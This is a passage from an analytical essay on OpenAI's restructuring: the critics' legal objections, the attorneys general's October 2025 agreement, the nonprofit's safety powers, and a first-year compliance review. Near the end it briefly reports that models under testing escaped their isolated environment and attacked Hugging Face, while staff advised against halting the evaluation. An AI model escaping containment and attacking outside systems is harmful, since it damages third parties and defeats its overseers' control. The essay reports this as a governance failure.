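Weiss agreed and added that being first does not decide who shapes a technology. Xerox developed the graphical user interface, but Apple packaged it in a computer that many people wanted, and Microsoft later gained an advantage with a product that suited developers better.

This answers Rozenshtein's objection, but it makes Hedley's case depend more on whether OpenAI could have raised enough money without converting. He accepted that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to have the influence its founders wanted, because competitors have little reason to copy a company that has fallen behind. If the old structure would have left OpenAI short of capital, keeping it might have produced a well-governed company with little influence on its competitors.

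## The revised plan, the attorneys general's decision and its aftermath

On 5 May, twelve days after the April letter became public, OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the nonprofit would control the new PBC and own a large share of it, and that both would have the same mission. However, OpenAI would remove the profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also wrote that making OpenAI's services available to everyone currently took hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions.

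### What shareholder control would mean

Many people saw the announcement as a retreat, but Hedley told Frazier and colleagues that he doubted OpenAI had scaled anything back. It still planned to turn the LLC into a PBC and have the nonprofit exchange its interest for shares. The only addition was voting control for the nonprofit, probably through special voting rights. The Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering such rights as a defence against a takeover by Musk. Hedley's "cynical, best guess" was that OpenAI had repackaged an old idea as a concession, though he later said he wanted to be careful about speculating on its motives.

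At least one large investor also thought the revision was minor. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes SoftBank's finance chief as saying that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective. SoftBank had good reason to study the plan closely, but it also had a reason to reassure its shareholders.

Hedley's group explained its legal objections in a follow-up letter to the attorneys general, dated 12 May. He signed it with Whitmer, Calvin, Whitmer's colleague Vivian Dong and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law scholar who has written a book on public benefit corporations. The letter's tone was warmer than Hedley's on the podcast. Not For Private Gain wrote that the revision "might be a step in the right direction" and that the nonprofit's board seemed open to outside concerns.

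The group mainly argued that a controlling shareholder has much less power than a manager. The nonprofit could elect the PBC's directors and perhaps remove them, but it would no longer run the company. The directors would have a PBC's usual duty to balance interests, regardless of who elected them.

If the directors released a model before finishing its safety tests because a delay would lose the company a funding round, the nonprofit could fire them. But their successors would have the same duty to balance investors' interests with the mission, and might make the same choice. The attorneys general could do little, because their authority over the mission is limited to the nonprofit's own powers.

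This argument goes slightly too far, because balancing leaves room for judgment, and a nonprofit that chooses all the directors can choose people who give the mission great weight. But that only helps if the nonprofit's own board is independent of the company, and its independence became a problem later.

The group asked the attorneys general to require a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that put the mission and the Charter above all other interests. It also wanted the nonprofit to keep at least the powers it had over the LLC or, failing that, another enforcer as independent and strong as the attorneys general. The signatories left out the profit caps and the ownership of AGI to focus on this legal duty.

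Weiss's point about private contracts was a fair criticism of judging the plan by the default rules. He added that recent changes to Delaware law had made it easier for shareholders to take over decisions that normally belong to the board. But OpenAI had published no other terms to judge, and investors can use such contracts just as the nonprofit can.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 15 May. They were answering the California coalition's petition, not Hedley's group. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they wrote that only the nonprofit could appoint the PBC's directors and that it could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for a sale or a change of mission. Hedley had been too pessimistic about the nonprofit's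 power over directors, as he had thought it would most likely be able to appoint them but not fire them.

However, the lawyers confirmed his larger concern by acknowledging that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission with other interests.

They also denied that OpenAI was planning a conversion, because the nonprofit would stay a nonprofit and only its subsidiary would change form. They therefore rejected the comparison with hospital conversions, which Hedley considered the relevant precedent. They compared OpenAI instead to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls a for-profit company that earns revenue and makes deals with companies such as Google. The Mozilla example shows that a charity can pursue its purpose through a company, but it doesn't answer the group's complaint that OpenAI's nonprofit would give up management of its company in return for weaker powers.

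The lawyers made a stronger case about money, the April letter's weakest point. They wrote that many potential investors had "declined to invest" because OpenAI could not offer ordinary equity. Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion.

Obsolete objected that Bloomberg had described OpenAI's October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, because a round can attract more money than a company will accept while some investors stay away. The lawyers did not say who had declined or how much OpenAI had lost as a result. Their letter is evidence that the old structure put some investors off, but it does not show that the structure would have left OpenAI short of capital.

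The lawyers also suggested that OpenAI's critics were repeating the arguments of its competitors, especially Musk. Hedley's group told Obsolete that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one.

OpenAI had still not explained the details by August, when more than 100 people and organisations signed an open letter with seven questions about the plan, including whether OpenAI would keep its legal duty to put the mission first and whether it would commercialise AGI. Encode (2025) credits the letter jointly to Not for Private Gain's lead authors, the watchdog The Midas Project, and the California coalition, by then named EyesOnOpenAI. Encode's announcement quotes Calvin but does not mention Hedley, so Hedley's part in the letter is unclear.

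### The October agreement

On 28 October 2025 the attorneys general announced that, in return for the 20 concessions, they would not oppose the restructuring. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's terms but contains no finding that the restructuring would advance the mission, which was the test the April letter had relied on. Bonta based his agreement not to object on OpenAI's commitments and its assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

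The term most important to Hedley's argument requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. In Hedley's example of a model that needs two more months of testing, the directors could not consider the money a delay would cost. OpenAI had to write this rule into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, as the group had wanted, but the group had asked for it to cover every decision.

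Its value therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue. Deciding whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities clearly counts. But moving computing power from safety research to a new product might look like ordinary budgeting, and the directors could then weigh profit as usual.

The nonprofit also kept the SSC, which can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter, the committee's chair, can attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be a PBC director. OpenAI had to give the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety decisions. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board document that sets out the full scope of the committee's authority.

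The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, but it shares the power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shares, the nonprofit has 26% of the votes, and removing a director against its wishes would require about 90% of the other 74%. That protection will weaken as new share issues dilute the nonprofit's stake.

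The revised plan protected the Charter less strongly than it protected the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's announcement, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), lists the PBC's use of the Charter's principles among OpenAI's commitments. California's memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as containing the principles the PBC will use. But OpenAI did not put the stop-and-assist commitment in the certificate of incorporation, a step Not For Private Gain says would be necessary to bind the PBC legally.

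The table compares the safeguards that Hedley's group wanted to keep or add with the outcome.

| What the group sought | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mission above profit in all decisions | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control as strong as under the LLC | Power over directors and safety decisions, but no general management |
| Enforcement by the attorneys general | Kept for the nonprofit's remaining powers, with new reporting duties |
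| A more independent nonprofit board with its own resources | A second nonprofit-only director within a year, and access to PBC staff and technology |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Kept in the Charter, but not in the certificate of incorporation |
| Profit caps | Abolished |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | Abandoned |

The nonprofit received 26% of the company in place of its right to profits above the caps. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the stake at about $130 billion. The nonprofit also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years.

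Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI ends up worth $500 billion, they would have taken nearly all of it under the old structure, whereas the nonprofit now gets $130 billion. At $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion and now gets $1.3 trillion plus the warrant. Ignoring the warrant and dilution, the nonprofit in this example does better under the new structure up to a value of about $1.35 trillion and worse above that. OpenAI has not disclosed the actual caps or the warrant's terms, so outsiders cannot calculate the real break-even point.

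The warrant may also affect safety decisions. Not For Private Gain pointed out that it rewards the nonprofit for fast growth, while the nonprofit's SSC is supposed to slow the company down when necessary.

### Hedley's verdict

Hedley signed the November statement with Whitmer, Dong and Calvin. They called the restructuring "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. The nonprofit had lost the general control of the company and the claim to AGI that it held under the 2019 structure. But it had kept a good deal of power, whereas the December 2024 plan would have made it a minority shareholder running charitable programmes.

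Hedley took a similar view in comments to Obsolete on the day of the decision. He called the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the SSC's power to stop a release "silver linings". He was less impressed by the nonprofit's power over the PBC's directors, because the two boards had the same members except for Kolter, so directors judging the PBC's performance for the nonprofit would be judging themselves.

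Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, thought this problem was somewhat less serious, because the directors still owed the nonprofit a duty that the attorneys general could enforce. That is true, but an official can more easily prove that a director broke a specific promise than that the director gave too much weight to the wrong company. The November statement therefore proposed measures that outsiders could check over the following year, including a qualified new nonprofit director, an independent chief executive for the nonprofit and full-time staff for the SSC.

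### How much the campaign contributed

The best evidence of the group's influence is that the October terms resemble its May letter. The group had asked for a mission clause in the certificate of incorporation and for the power to fire directors. The attorneys general obtained both, though the mission clause was narrower than the one the group had requested. But OpenAI's lawyers promised the power to fire directors just three days after the date of the letter, so it may already have been part of the negotiations.

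The attorneys general had also begun their inquiries long before Hedley's group wrote to them. Delaware opened its review in October 2024 and hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser. It says its aims from the outset were to put the safety mission first, keep the nonprofit in control and get it fair treatment. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half. Delaware says the two attorneys general prompted the May reversal, while OpenAI credits them and unnamed "civic leaders". None of these accounts mentions Not for Private Gain.

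Fortune (2025) reported that several nonprofits and former employees were also lobbying the attorneys general, and Musk's lawsuit was still under way. In September 2025 the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about deaths linked to ChatGPT and said its charitable mission required it to make its products safe. Obsolete cited reporting that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring, although Altman said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if sued.

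Hedley and his co-authors gave the attorneys general a detailed legal case and helped keep public attention on control rather than price. This plausibly helped, but there is no direct evidence that it changed any particular term, and the November statement thanks other advocates and the attorneys general's staff for the improvements.

### The first year under the agreement

In September 2026 the website published a report on OpenAI's compliance. Five people from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI signed it. Hedley did not, so the findings are not evidence of his views. He talked to The New Yorker for its investigation of Altman, published that year. He was advising the Forecasting Research Institute in May 2025, but it is unclear whether he still does.

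The report came two months after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this the new structure's most significant test so far. In late June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The signatories did not know whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warning signs.

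They assessed 20 commitments and rated 13 as compliant or presumably compliant. Three were potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the resources OpenAI owed the nonprofit, and the independence of the PBC's board. The ratings are cautious because much of the relevant information is private. For example, the Hugging Face attack suggests poor safety decisions, but it does not prove that directors were thinking of shareholders when they or their staff made those decisions.

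The nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but it had no chief executive and there was no public sign of anyone working full-time to help the SSC oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". This is close to the division of labour in the December 2024 plan, even though the nonprofit now has formal power over safety.

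OpenAI has met one of the outstanding commitments. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, says that Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026 as its second director without a seat on the PBC's board. Christiano has a background in AI safety, as Hedley and his co-authors had wanted for a new director. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, but had not published the first one when the September assessment appeared.

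California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses both the nonprofit and the PBC of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Its title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state could have brought such claims even if OpenAI had never been a charity, because it can use these laws against ordinary companies too.
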